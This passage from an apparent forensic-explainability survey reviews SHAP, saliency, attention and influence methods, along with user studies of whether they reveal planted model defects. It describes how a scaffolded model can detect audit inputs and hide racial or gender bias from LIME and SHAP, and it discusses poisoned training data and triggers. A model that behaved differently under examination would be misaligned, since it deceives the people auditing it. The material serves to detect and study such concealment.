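A dishonest developer can also exploit impossible combinations to hide a model's bias. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that discriminated on real cases but not on the artificial ones that explanation methods generate. On real cases, the models decided by race alone for two crime datasets and by gender alone for a credit dataset. Each model had a scaffold designed to detect artificial inputs, which applied the biased rule to inputs that appeared real and otherwise used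 a rule based on a feature unrelated to race or gender. LIME and SHAP then often presented the unrelated feature as the main reason for the decision. The attack worked better against LIME than against SHAP.

The X-ray example shows how this can happen. Suppose a developer adds a detector for edited images, and the model scores edited images only on the bone, giving 0.8 if it is broken and 0.2 if it is not. The real tagged image of a broken bone still gets 0.8, and a real untagged image of an unbroken bone still gets 0.2. The examiner has to edit the image to fill in the two middle rows of the first table, and the detector flags the edits. The output is now 0.8 for the broken bone alone and 0.2 for the tag alone, so the tag's SHAP value falls from 0.45 to zero and the bone's rises from 0.15 to 0.6. A patient with a real, untagged fracture still gets 0.4 and goes home untreated.

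The detector would also defeat the simple test of erasing the tag from an image. An examiner who suspects deliberate concealment needs real images that differ in little except the tag, such as scans of similar fractures from different hospitals. An honest developer has no reason to build such a detector, so in most incidents the choice of baseline is probably a greater danger than sabotage. The attack is still a standard test for new explanation methods. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) repeats it on the same three datasets and claims that its own method is immune.

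Work since 2017 has mostly narrowed what people can claim from SHAP values. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude from a survey of 105 works that every attribution method depends on assumptions. They cite an experiment by Krishna and colleagues with six methods and four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 means an identical order of features, and 0 means no relation. Sarpong and Commey propose that anyone who reports attribution values should also report the baseline, the treatment of missing features and the other choices behind them.

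If those choices are on record, a SHAP value can support the narrow functional claim that, on this image and compared with this baseline, the tag accounts for 0.45 of the model's output. It can't show which training images led the model to use the tag. SHAP values are also a poor way to look for a hidden behaviour, because a trigger has no effect on them if it is absent from both the examiner's input and the baseline.

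### Saliency maps

The simplest saliency map colours each pixel j by the size of the gradient ∂f/∂xⱼ, the rate at which the model's output changes when the pixel becomes slightly brighter. Computing this gradient requires access to the model's weights, or at least to its gradients.

A gradient describes the effect of very small changes, whereas an examiner usually wants to know what would happen if the tag were gone. Raskutti and colleagues explain that if a model never depends on a feature, the gradient for that feature is zero everywhere, but a zero gradient at one image doesn't show that the feature is irrelevant even close to that image.

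Suppose the brightness of the tag, t, runs from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully visible), and the model's output is:

f(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(12t − 2))

The output is 0.12 without the tag and 0.99995 with it, so erasing the tag would lower the output by 0.88. But the curve has flattened out by t = 1, where its slope is only about 0.0005. A gradient map of the tagged image would therefore leave the tag almost completely dark, and an examiner might conclude that the model doesn't use the feature that decides its answer.

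Integrated Gradients, a later method, avoids this problem. It starts from a baseline image x′, moves in small steps towards the real image x, and averages the gradients along the way:

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xⱼ dα

Here α is the fraction of the way from the baseline to the image. In the example, an untagged baseline gives the tag its full 0.88. As with SHAP, the values for all the pixels add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the image and the baseline. But the examiner again has to choose the baseline, and a tagged one would give the tag a value of zero.

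A map can look convincing because it resembles the picture, whatever formula produced it. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Julius Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for maps that depend too little on the model. The first compares an image classifier's maps before and after its trained weights are replaced with random numbers, layer by layer. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its map should look different. The second compares the model's maps with those of a copy trained on the same images with shuffled labels. The copy can memorise the labels but cannot learn any real connection between image and label, so its maps should also differ.

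Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it works backwards through the network, produced nearly the same map after the upper layers were randomised. It behaved much like an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines the objects in any picture.

In the X-ray case, the printed tag has sharp white edges on a dark background, so an edge detector would mark it in every image, whether or not the model used it. Such a mark therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1. An examiner with white-box access can run the first test on the system under investigation by randomising the weights, redrawing the map and checking whether it still highlights the tag.

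Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. In 2023, Alexander Binder and colleagues showed that maps of random noise easily score well on it, because the noise differs from one run to the next. They also found that randomising the upper layers leaves part of the network's behaviour intact, because strongly active parts of the lower layers tend to keep a strong effect on the output. Even a faithful map should therefore not change completely. Researchers now have less reason to accept or reject a method based on this test alone. Adebayo and colleagues moved on to models with planted defects in 2020 and 2022.

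It is also well documented, according to Sarpong and Commey, that an adversary can produce almost any attribution map while barely changing the prediction. A gradient map can at most support the claim that the output is sensitive to small changes in one region of one image. To show that the model relied on the tag, the examiner still has to remove the tag and test the model again.

### Attention maps

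A transformer reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, a component called an attention head decides how much to take from each token. It computes a score sᵢ for token i and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

αᵢ = e^sᵢ / Σⱼ e^sⱼ

The weights are positive and add up to 1. The head then multiplies each token's value vector (a list of numbers that holds the content the token can contribute) by the token's weight, and adds up the results. An attention map displays the weights. Examiners need access to the model's internals to draw a map, and they need to choose which map to draw, because a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 maps for a single text.

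Suppose an attention head gives the words "old healed fracture" scores of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the map shows "old" in the brightest colour. For simplicity, let each value vector be a single number: 0.1 for "old", 3 for "healed" and 0.5 for "fracture". Multiplying each weight by its value gives contributions of about 0.07, 0.73 and 0.05. "Healed" therefore contributes about eleven times as much as "old", although "old" looks more important on the map.

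In 2019, *Attention is not Explanation*, by Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace, opened a well-known dispute about these maps. The dispute mainly concerned recurrent networks, an older kind of language model, with one attention layer on top. Jain and Wallace first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, its gradient and the change in the output when they left the word out. The correlations were generally weak. They then kept the rest of the trained model fixed and either shuffled the attention weights or searched for weights as different as possible from the originals. In many cases the prediction hardly changed. They argued that if very different weights lead to the same answer, nobody can cite the original weights as the reason for it.

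Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a model learns its attention weights together with all its other parts, so weights that a researcher swaps in afterwards, separately for each text, don't belong to any model that training would produce. They also argued that finding another explanation does not make the first one false.

In their own experiments, they first gave every word the same attention weight, and on some of the datasets the model did about as well as before. Attention contributed little on those datasets, so altering it there could not reveal much. Next, they trained whole adversarial models to make nearly the same predictions as the original with attention weights as different as possible. They succeeded, but the weights were harder to change than Jain and Wallace's word-by-word search had suggested. Finally, they put the learned weights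 into a simpler model that processed each word separately. The original weights helped this model more than the adversarial ones did, so they evidently contained information about which words mattered for the task.

"Attention is not Explanation" and "Attention is not not Explanation" contradict each other less than their titles suggest. In the second, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave good reasons to think that attention weights are not arbitrary. But a forensic examiner wants to conclude that a particular word led to a particular answer, and neither paper showed that a large attention weight establishes this.

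Later work on transformers added further reasons for caution:

- In 2020, Gino Brunner and colleagues proved that when a text has more tokens than a head's value vectors have dimensions, different sets of weights can produce exactly the same output from that head.
- Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema pointed out the same year that the layers of a transformer mix information from different tokens. By the upper layers, a weight on the position of "healed" is no longer a weight on the word alone. They combined the weights of all layers into a single estimate, which agreed better than the raw weights with the effect of removing words.
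- Also in 2020, Goro Kobayashi and colleagues multiplied each weight by the size of the vector it applies to, as in the example above. In BERT, a widely used language model, many of the largest weights fell on markers that separate sentences, and their vectors turned out to be very small.
- In 2023, Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues found that language models put a great deal of attention on the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens mean.

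An attention map can show where one head took its information from at one step. It may suggest which word to remove or replace in an experiment, and the result of that experiment would be the evidence. Other tools, such as sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, examine the content of a model's internal activity, which attention weights do not show.

### Influence scores

SHAP values, saliency maps and attention maps concern how a trained model handles an input, while an influence score concerns which training data a behaviour came from. Computing the score requires the model's weights and the training data, so usually only the developer can do it.

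An influence score estimates a leave-one-out effect, which is how much the model's loss L on a query, z′, would change if the model were trained without one example, z. The loss is a number that is high when the model does badly on an example. Measuring the effect directly would take a new training run for every training example.

Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought from statistics to deep learning in 2017, estimate the effect without retraining. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, set out the reasoning:

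1. Instead of removing z outright, change its weight in training by a tiny amount. Removing it altogether corresponds to a change of −1/n, where n is the number of training examples.
2. At the end of ideal training, the parameters θ sit at the lowest point of the total loss, where the slope is zero. Changing the weight of z tilts the surface slightly, so the lowest point moves. How far it moves depends on how strongly z pulls on the parameters and on how curved the surface is.
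3. Multiply this shift by the slope of the query's loss to find out how much the loss on z′ changes.

In the form that Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, use, the score is:

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Each ∇L is a gradient, the list of slopes of the loss for all the model's parameters. H is the Hessian, the square table of second derivatives describing how the total loss curves. Its inverse, H⁻¹, enlarges the effect in directions where the loss curves little, because a small gradient moves the parameters a long way there. Dividing the score by n gives the estimated rise in the query's loss after removing z.

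A positive score in this form means that z supported the behaviour. Zhu and Cangelosi put a minus sign in front, so for them a positive score means that z harmed it. An examiner who combines results from two programs has to check which convention each one follows.

An influence function can closely estimate the effect of removing a training example. Suppose a very small model predicts fractures in tagged images by averaging its training labels, with 1 for a fracture and 0 for none. With three fractures among four images, it predicts 0.75. Removing one of the fractures would lower the prediction to 0.667, and the influence function estimates 0.688. With 300 fractures among 400 images, removing one would change the prediction by −0.000627, and the estimated change is −0.000625.

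Neural networks lack the properties that make this work. Their loss surfaces have many flat or downward-curving directions, and developers usually stop training before reaching a minimum, so the formula can be undefined. Researchers usually respond by replacing H with a better-behaved approximation and adding a small constant, called damping, to its diagonal. Sindlinger and colleagues cite 2022 work by Juhan Bae and colleagues showing that these changes move the result away from the leave-one-out effect it is supposed to estimate. The full Hessian is also very large. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has about 124 million parameters, so its Hessian would have some 15 quadrillion entries. Every practical method for language models therefore uses a rough substitute.

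### Training noise

The true leave-one-out effect can itself be unstable, because the weights start at random values and the examples arrive in random order. Two training runs on identical data therefore produce different models. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, examined whether the effect of removing one example can be distinguished from these differences.

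Researchers trained small image classifiers from ten random starts, with and without each training image, and kept five versions of the model from each run. For handwritten digits, pairing each of 150 training images with each of 900 test images gave 135,000 pairs. For each pair they calculated a p-value, roughly the probability of seeing an effect this large if removing the training image made no real difference. Scientists often require a p-value below 0.05. The average was 0.33 for the digits and 0.69 for a set of 500 small photographs. When they fixed the starting weights and varied only the order of the training examples, the average fell to 0.025 for the digits but was 0.79 for a larger transformer model.

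For most pairs, then, there was no stable answer to whether the image caused the prediction. Pairs with a consistent effect were rare. Influence functions and two simpler methods also failed to find the right answer where there was one. In the digits experiment, none of their average scores correlated with the results of retraining. One of these methods, which compares only the directions of two gradients, gave very stable scores, with an average p-value of 0.003. Nguyen and colleagues regard this as overconfidence, because the true effects were not stable. An examiner who got the same score every time could easily assume it was accurate.

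The experiments used tiny datasets and simple tasks, so the exact figures won't apply to large models. Removing examples one at a time also has a more basic problem. If the trauma centre supplied 1,000 tagged images, removing any one of them leaves 999 from which the model can learn the same pattern. Each image's individual effect could be close to zero even though the group as a whole explains the behaviour, and most forensic conclusions depend on the group's effect.

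### Retraining without the suspected data

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence scores on groups of training sentences whose effect they had confirmed. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and removed every training sentence in which automatic filters detected it. They then trained one language model on all the data and another on the filtered data. If only the first model handled the construction correctly, the removed sentences must have been the source of that ability. The researchers could then check whether influence scores identified those sentences.

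The models used the GPT-2 design and were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. The grammatical tests covered sentences like "There are few cars", questions like "Which girls ran?", words like "anymore" that normally need a negative, and reflexives like "himself". The factual tests covered relations such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. To isolate the property being tested, the researchers ranked a sample of about five million training sentences by how much more each one influenced the correct version of a query than an incorrect one ("The boy hurt himself" against "The boy hurt herself"). They then counted how many of the top ten sentences for each query had that property.

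The baseline was BM25, a standard text-search formula that ranks sentences by the words they share with the query, without using the model. The table gives results for the models trained on the most data. The influence column shows the best result from the three methods tested.

| Property | Accuracy with all data | Accuracy after filtering | Top ten with the property, influence scores | Text search |
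|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few..." | 98.1% | 91.3% | up to 86% | lower |
| "Which girls..." | 58.7% | 44.5% | up to 51% | about equal |
| "Anymore", "ever" | 86.0% | 54.0% | up to 51% | lower |
| "Himself", "herself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | up to 30% | 100% |
| Facts, mixed texts | 18.8% | 15.1% | up to 35% | lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | up to 26% | lower |

The scores carried information, since sentences with the property ranked above the others on average in most conditions. But an examiner typically looks at the top of a list, and for facts, only about three of the first ten sentences mentioned both of the things that the fact connects.

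Text search found the reflexives perfectly, presumably because the correct and incorrect versions differ in a single word and searching for that word is enough. It did poorly on facts partly because of how the test was designed. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" also differ in one word, so the search looked only for "France", but a sentence counted as a hit only if it also mentioned Paris. When the researchers ranked sentences by the correct statement alone, text search improved substantially. They also cite two earlier studies, from 2022 and 2025, in which text search beat influence methods at finding sentences that state a fact. An examiner therefore has good reason to run a text search first, since it takes almost no computation, and then ask what the influence scores add.

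A highly ranked sentence without the property was not necessarily a mistake, since many were related to it. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself". Others ranked high for less interesting reasons. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences for one method contained only one of the two names in a fact, and 22% were fragments without a proper verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute the fragments to a step in the calculation that puts all examples on the same scale, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

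These results weaken the case for "high confidence" based on training-data attribution, as in Dehghantanha and Homayoun's example of the poisoned financial adviser. A suspicious document at the top of the list could be the source of the behaviour, a related text, or a short text that happens to contain the right name. The study is limited because its models were small by present standards, each was trained from a single random start, and the researchers picked properties that plausibly depend on particular sentences. They expected the facts to be such a case, yet filtering out the supporting sentences lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points, so some behaviours may not come from any small set of training texts that an examiner could find.

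Sindlinger and colleagues' method of confirming the source of an ability may be more useful for forensic work than the scores. An examiner can use influence scores and text search to collect suspected examples, then train a model without any of them, ideally several times from different random starts, and see whether the behaviour disappears. With a very large model, this is possible only on a smaller copy, and the examiner would have to argue that the copy learns the behaviour in the same way.

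## Whether people find faults in models with these outputs

Sindlinger and colleagues checked influence scores against a known answer, but they did not ask anyone to reach a verdict with them. In a few other experiments, researchers have shown people a model's explainability outputs, often after planting a defect, and asked them to rate the model or predict its answers. These studies are the closest to forensic work because participants judge the model itself, but the researchers did not recruit forensic examiners. Most participants had some background in computing or machine learning, and they worked on prepared exercises, not real incidents.

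### Defective dog classifiers

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells image classifiers. The researchers recruited them through a university mailing list, and more than 80% had some experience of machine learning. Each model sorted photographs of dogs into ten breeds. Participants saw photographs of four breeds at a time, with the model's answers and saliency maps. They rated whether the model was ready for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

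Besides a sound model, participants met four kinds of fault:

- The researchers trained one model on randomly shuffled labels.
- They reset the last layer of another model to random values.
- They gave a sound model breeds that it had never learned to recognise.
- They trained one model on photographs in which each breed always had its own background. Every beagle appeared in front of a canyon, and every Great Pyrenees in snow.

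With shuffled labels, a reset layer or unfamiliar breeds, the models visibly named the wrong breeds. Participants rejected these models, and most said it was because of the wrong names, not the maps. They were less firm in rejecting the model that relied on backgrounds. The researchers tested it on photographs with the same backgrounds, so its answers probably looked right.

The researchers concluded that people failed to identify defective models from the maps and relied mainly on the predictions. The average ratings support this only in part:

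| Type of map | Sound model | Model that relied on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many slightly noisy copies of a picture. With gradient and SmoothGrad maps, participants were much less willing to sell the defective model than the sound one. With Integrated Gradients, they rated the defective model slightly higher. Only the maps differed between the rows, so the maps evidently influenced the ratings. But the study had no group without maps, so it can't show whether any map worked better than noticing that all the beagles stood in front of a canyon.

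The maps did contain relevant information. In a separate test without participants, Adebayo and colleagues trained a model to tell birds from dogs, with the birds always against the sky and the dogs always in a bamboo forest. Twelve of 15 methods produced maps that at least moderately resembled an ideal map marking only the background. In the study with people, most participants who rated the background-reliant model said that the map did not highlight the part they expected, but some recommended the model anyway.

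Relying on predictions is of limited use to an examiner, who already knows when an investigation begins that the system gave a wrong answer. Wrong breed names show that something is broken, but shuffled labels and a reset layer can both produce them. Participants had to decide whether a model was fit for sale, and they could do that without knowing which fault it had.

### A tag, a stripe and a blur

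Two years later, *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) addressed the harder problem of whether outputs reveal a shortcut that nobody has mentioned. Models learn such shortcuts in practice. The paper cites a 2019 study by Marcus Badgeley and colleagues in which a model for detecting hip fractures relied on the type of scanner.

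The researchers used three sets of pictures: X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. The hand X-ray model had to sort each patient into one of five stages of bone development. To plant a shortcut, the researchers altered the training pictures of only one stage, pre-puberty, by adding a hospital tag reading "MGH", adding vertical stripes, or blurring the background. None of these signals is medically related to age, but in the altered data each one identified the pre-puberty stage.

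The researchers then checked that the model had learned the shortcut. They took pictures that had no signal and that the model did not class as pre-puberty, added the signal, and measured the share for which the model's output changed to pre-puberty. They called this share the spurious score. They counted a model as spurious if its score was above 0.85 for one of the signals, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

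To evaluate saliency maps, they used a measure of how similar two images look. On their reading, a score of 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. They made three comparisons:

- Known-signal detection compares the spurious model's map of a picture containing the signal with an ideal map that marks only the signal. A high score is good.
- Cause for concern compares the spurious and normal models' maps of ordinary pictures, without the signal. A high score is bad, because an examiner who looks only at ordinary pictures gets no warning.
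- False alarm compares the two models' maps of pictures that contain the signal. A high score is bad, because a sound model then looks as if it uses the signal. In a variant, the researchers compared the normal model's map with the ideal map.

The results for the hand X-rays were:

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: known-signal detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
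| Tag: cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag: false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag: false alarm, ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur: known-signal detection | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur: cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur: false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

When a picture contained the tag and the model relied on it, the maps marked the tag fairly well. The researchers found much the same for the stripes. But even an examiner who suspected the blur would have learned little from the maps.

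The tag results look less impressive beside those of the normal model. The normal model's gradient maps had a similarity of 0.56 to the ideal map, compared with 0.65 for the model that used the tag. With the dog photographs, the normal model scored higher, at 0.76 compared with 0.71 for the spurious model. These are similarity scores, not hit rates, so they cannot be turned into a likelihood ratio, but they suggest that a bright tag on a gradient map should barely change an examiner's belief about whether the model uses the tag. Guided Backpropagation was best at marking a known tag and worst for false alarms, as expected of a method that behaves like an edge detector.

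Adebayo and colleagues read the cause-for-concern scores as evidence that the maps give no warning of an unknown tag. By their own scale, this is true only of Guided Backpropagation. The other three methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity, so the two models' maps of ordinary pictures looked different. It is unclear how much this difference would help an examiner, who rarely has an otherwise identical sound model to compare with the suspect one. Two sound models might also differ just as much, since training is partly random, and the study did not include that comparison.

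### Concept scores and influence scores on the same models

The researchers also tested a method called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). The user collects pictures that contain some concept, such as a hospital tag, and others that don't. A simple classifier uses the model's internal activity to separate the two groups, which gives a direction in that activity corresponding to the concept. The concept score measures how much the model's output for a class changes when the activity moves slightly in that direction.

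TCAV's concept scores revealed reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name, but did less well with the blur. When the researchers tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and other regions that a radiologist would inspect, the scores of normal and spurious models were statistically indistinguishable. TCAV also seemed less prone to false alarms than saliency maps. Its main limitation is that it can reveal reliance only on concepts that someone has thought to test.

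The researchers tested influence scores by ranking the training pictures by their influence on a test picture. When the test picture contained the planted signal, more of the top-ranked pictures also contained it for spurious models than for normal ones. This was true of all three signals, including the blur, which the other outputs had largely missed. But the user had to choose a test picture with the signal and then notice that the top-ranked pictures shared it.

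A common quality check for influence scores measures the share of top-ranked training pictures that belong to the same class as the test picture. This share rose in the defective models, probably because a shortcut found in only one class gives that class's pictures something in common. An examiner who relied on the check would therefore have trusted the defective models more. The influence scores came from simpler models that the researchers had trained to imitate the original networks, so the scores describe those networks only indirectly.

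### Two hundred people with and without a warning

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate dog classifiers on the same five-point scale as in 2020. About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and 52 were unfamiliar with the subject. Each participant saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influence rankings or, in the control condition, only the model's predictions. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals but did not warn the other, "blinded" group. The table gives the median ratings.

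| | Normal model, blinded | Spurious model, blinded | Normal model, informed | Spurious model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence rankings | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The researchers concluded that none of the outputs was effective for blinded participants, because none led people to clearly reject the spurious model. That is a reasonable standard for a company deciding whether to use a model. But each of the three outputs did lower blinded participants' rating of the spurious model, from 4 with predictions alone to 3. The researchers mark all three results as statistically significant.

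A lower rating for a defective model is useful only if normal models keep their higher rating. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, blinded participants still gave the normal model a 4, one point above the defective model. With influence rankings, they gave the normal model a 3 as well, which looks like response bias from a general rise in suspicion rather than greater sensitivity to defects.

Only informed users of TCAV gave the spurious model a median rating below the midpoint, at 2. This is the main evidence from human users that an output works better when the user knows what to look for. But informed users of TCAV also gave the normal model a median of 3, one point lower than blinded users did, so the medians for the two models differed by one point in both groups. Judged by these medians, the warning made TCAV users stricter, but it isn't clear that it made them better at telling the models apart.

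The outputs look better when compared with the informed control group, which saw only predictions and rated the spurious model above the normal one. Participants with TCAV or SmoothGrad rated the normal model higher. However, these ratings are medians on a five-point scale, which can shift by a whole point when only a few people change their answers. Average ratings, or the share of people who rejected each model, would have been more informative.

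Participants were also not asked for a verdict such as "this model relies on the tag", or for a probability, so the study can't show whether those who rejected the spurious model had found the actual fault, or whether their confidence was justified.

### Forecasting a model's answers

Another way to test understanding is to ask people to predict a model's outputs. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, recruited 64 people with a technical background and showed them 14 new photographs. For half of the photographs, participants predicted whether a model would report a cat, and for the other half, whether it would report a horse. They could study 12 similar photographs with the model's results, and half of the participants also saw saliency maps for these examples. Participants earned an extra 50 pence for each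 correct prediction.

Participants made 60.7% of the forecasts correctly with maps and 55.1% without them, a difference that is only just statistically significant. Their confidence did not change, with a median of "slightly confident".

The figures are low for another reason. The model reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, sometimes wrongly, so answering "yes" every time would have been right in 71% of cases. Participants did not know this proportion, but they seem to have overestimated how often the model would be right. They forecast a correct answer in 67% of cases, but the model was correct in only 43%. Their forecasts were right for 79% of the photographs in which the model correctly found the animal. They were right less often about the model's errors, which are an examiner's main concern, at 47% for false detections and 37% for missed animals.

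Alqaraawi and colleagues also asked participants which features the model responded to. Of the features named by participants with maps, 84% were ones that a map can highlight, such as ears or legs. The share was 55% among participants without maps, who mentioned the background and colour more often. Maps directed attention to parts of the animal, which may help an examiner if one of those parts matters but could draw attention away from the cause if it is low contrast or blur.

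In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) asked participants to find a defect by comparing two models. Both models were supposed to detect trains and buses, but the researchers had trained one on cars, vans and trucks with the wrong labels. Participants studied 32 examples, then judged which model was more likely to classify each of 12 new pictures correctly. In a second task, they predicted whether blurring part of a picture would change the answer of a model without the defect.

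The researchers recruited 43 people with some machine-learning experience, excluded one and divided the rest among seven groups. One group saw no maps. The others saw SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or an "oracle" explanation, either with the examples only or with the test questions as well. The oracle was an artificial heat map that the researchers drew by simple rules to reveal the answer. For instance, participants comparing the two models could always find the right choice from the difference between the models' maps.

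| | Choosing the better model | Forecasting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|
| No maps | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Oracle, examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| SmoothGrad throughout | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM throughout | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle throughout | 75.6% | 68.1% |

None of these results differs significantly from that of the group without maps. With about six people in each group, the study could have detected only very large effects, so it does not prove that maps are useless. In the comparison closest to significance, people who had SmoothGrad maps throughout chose the better model 19 percentage points less often than people with no maps.

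The oracle's poor result is the most instructive because, in Guo and colleagues' terms, its maps had the highest possible theoretic value for choosing between the models, yet readers captured little of it. Many did not work out the rules. One participant who saw oracle maps thought that the better model looked for "long horizontal smears". A study that finds no benefit from a real saliency map may therefore reflect how people read heat maps more than the information in them.

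The participants' written descriptions of the models were closer to a forensic conclusion than their choices were. Five of the 12 people with oracle maps noticed that one model responded to cars, compared with one of the six people without maps and three of the 24 with real maps. In the blurring task, the model never changed its answer when it had originally reported no train or bus. Five of the six people without maps described this simple pattern, but only three of the 24 with real maps did. The groups were small, but real maps may have distracted people from something they would otherwise have seen in the model's answers.

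In a larger experiment, *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of map and analysed the results of 166 graduates in information and communication technology. For each of 12 classes of picture, participants saw three photographs with Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME maps. They then estimated how often the model classified that kind of picture correctly, and predicted its success on six more photographs.

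With Grad-CAM, the estimates missed the true accuracy by 18 percentage points on average, and 37% of the forecasts were wrong. With Guided Backpropagation the estimates were off by about 20 points, and with LIME by about 21. Grad-CAM was significantly better than both on the estimates, but on the forecasts it was significantly better only than LIME. No group worked without maps, so even Grad-CAM may not have helped.

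Participants did not notice which maps helped them more. Their trust and satisfaction ratings were about the same for all three kinds, which supports the case against using such ratings to choose a tool. Before the main task, 96% of participants agreed that they had developed a good understanding of how to evaluate a classifier with saliency maps. Guided Backpropagation did best on four of the seven mathematical scores that Kares and colleagues calculated, but people did better with Grad-CAM, so an examiner can't assume that a map with good scores will be easier to interpret correctly.

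### Data scientists with SHAP values

SHAP values are popular among data scientists, whose work is closer to a forensic examiner's than that of most study participants. In 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use SHAP and another interpretability tool to look for common problems in a model and its data, and surveyed 197 data scientists. They concluded in *Interpreting Interpretability* that data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and that few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

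*From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, including Kaur, 2026) examined whether experience makes a difference. The researchers watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists explore a model that predicted who survived the sinking of the Titanic. All participants had SHAP charts and a tutorial, and could also write their own code. At the end, they answered ten multiple-choice questions about the data and the model, and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 7.

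The novices got 80.9% of the answers right, with an average confidence of 5.95, and the experts got 74.2% right, with an average confidence of 6.1. With so few people and such varied scores, the 7-point gap in accuracy could easily be due to chance. There is no sign that experience made people more accurate, or that the experts' slightly higher confidence was justified. The study can't measure calibration because the confidence ratings were not probabilities.

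Novices organised their whole investigation around the SHAP charts and tended to treat them as the truth. They also invented stories to fit the charts, for example that older passengers failed to reach the lifeboats. One novice misremembered a chart as showing that men were more likely to survive, and took a prediction as correct because it agreed with this memory. Experts started with their own hypotheses and used SHAP selectively to check them. They looked at the data directly, asked how the SHAP values were calculated and often dismissed the charts.

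This caution did not always help. Some outputs showed signs that unusual data points had influenced the model too much. Several experts blamed SHAP for this and took it as a further reason to ignore the charts. Only two recognised that the problem lay in the data or the model and that they could use the charts to find it. Naqvi and colleagues therefore qualify the earlier finding of excessive trust, which in their study was mainly a weakness of novices. Experts were more likely to miss a warning because they distrusted the tool that provided it, and an examiner could make either mistake.

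Neither study compared people who had SHAP values with people who did not, so both are better evidence of how data scientists use the values than of whether the values help.

### How little is known about influence scores

There is even less evidence about influence scores. In 2023, Elisa Nguyen and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners about training-data attribution. Developers considered the quality of training data one of the main influences on a model's performance, but they selected and cleaned it mostly by experience. People who used models wanted explanations that would help them work with the model, and were open to seeing training examples for that purpose. Attribution methods were not well known among the interviewees, and none used them. The interviews suggest a need for such methods, but are no evidence that people would reach better conclusions with them.

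The study of 200 people is a rare controlled test of how people use influence rankings, and the rankings did not help participants tell the spurious model from the normal one. Adebayo and colleagues had tested influence scores without participants in their 2020 study, using the model that told birds from dogs by the background. For 50 test pictures with a planted background, they looked at the most influential 1% of the training pictures and found that, on average, 91% of these had the planted background too. That is a strong signal, at least for someone who already thinks to check the backgrounds.

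The difference between this 91% and the ratings of the 200 participants could have several causes. The models and planted signals were different, and the later scores came from imitations of the original models. A ranked list also requires a lot of interpretation. A person looking at 20 influential photographs of beagles may notice similar ears, poses or lighting before they notice a tag. They must then decide whether the shared feature explains the ranking or is just common among beagles.

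Both studies also used signals planted throughout one class. An examiner may have to find a few poisoned documents among billions, and no experiment described here tested whether people can do that with an influence ranking.

### Checking a suspicion and finding an unknown fault

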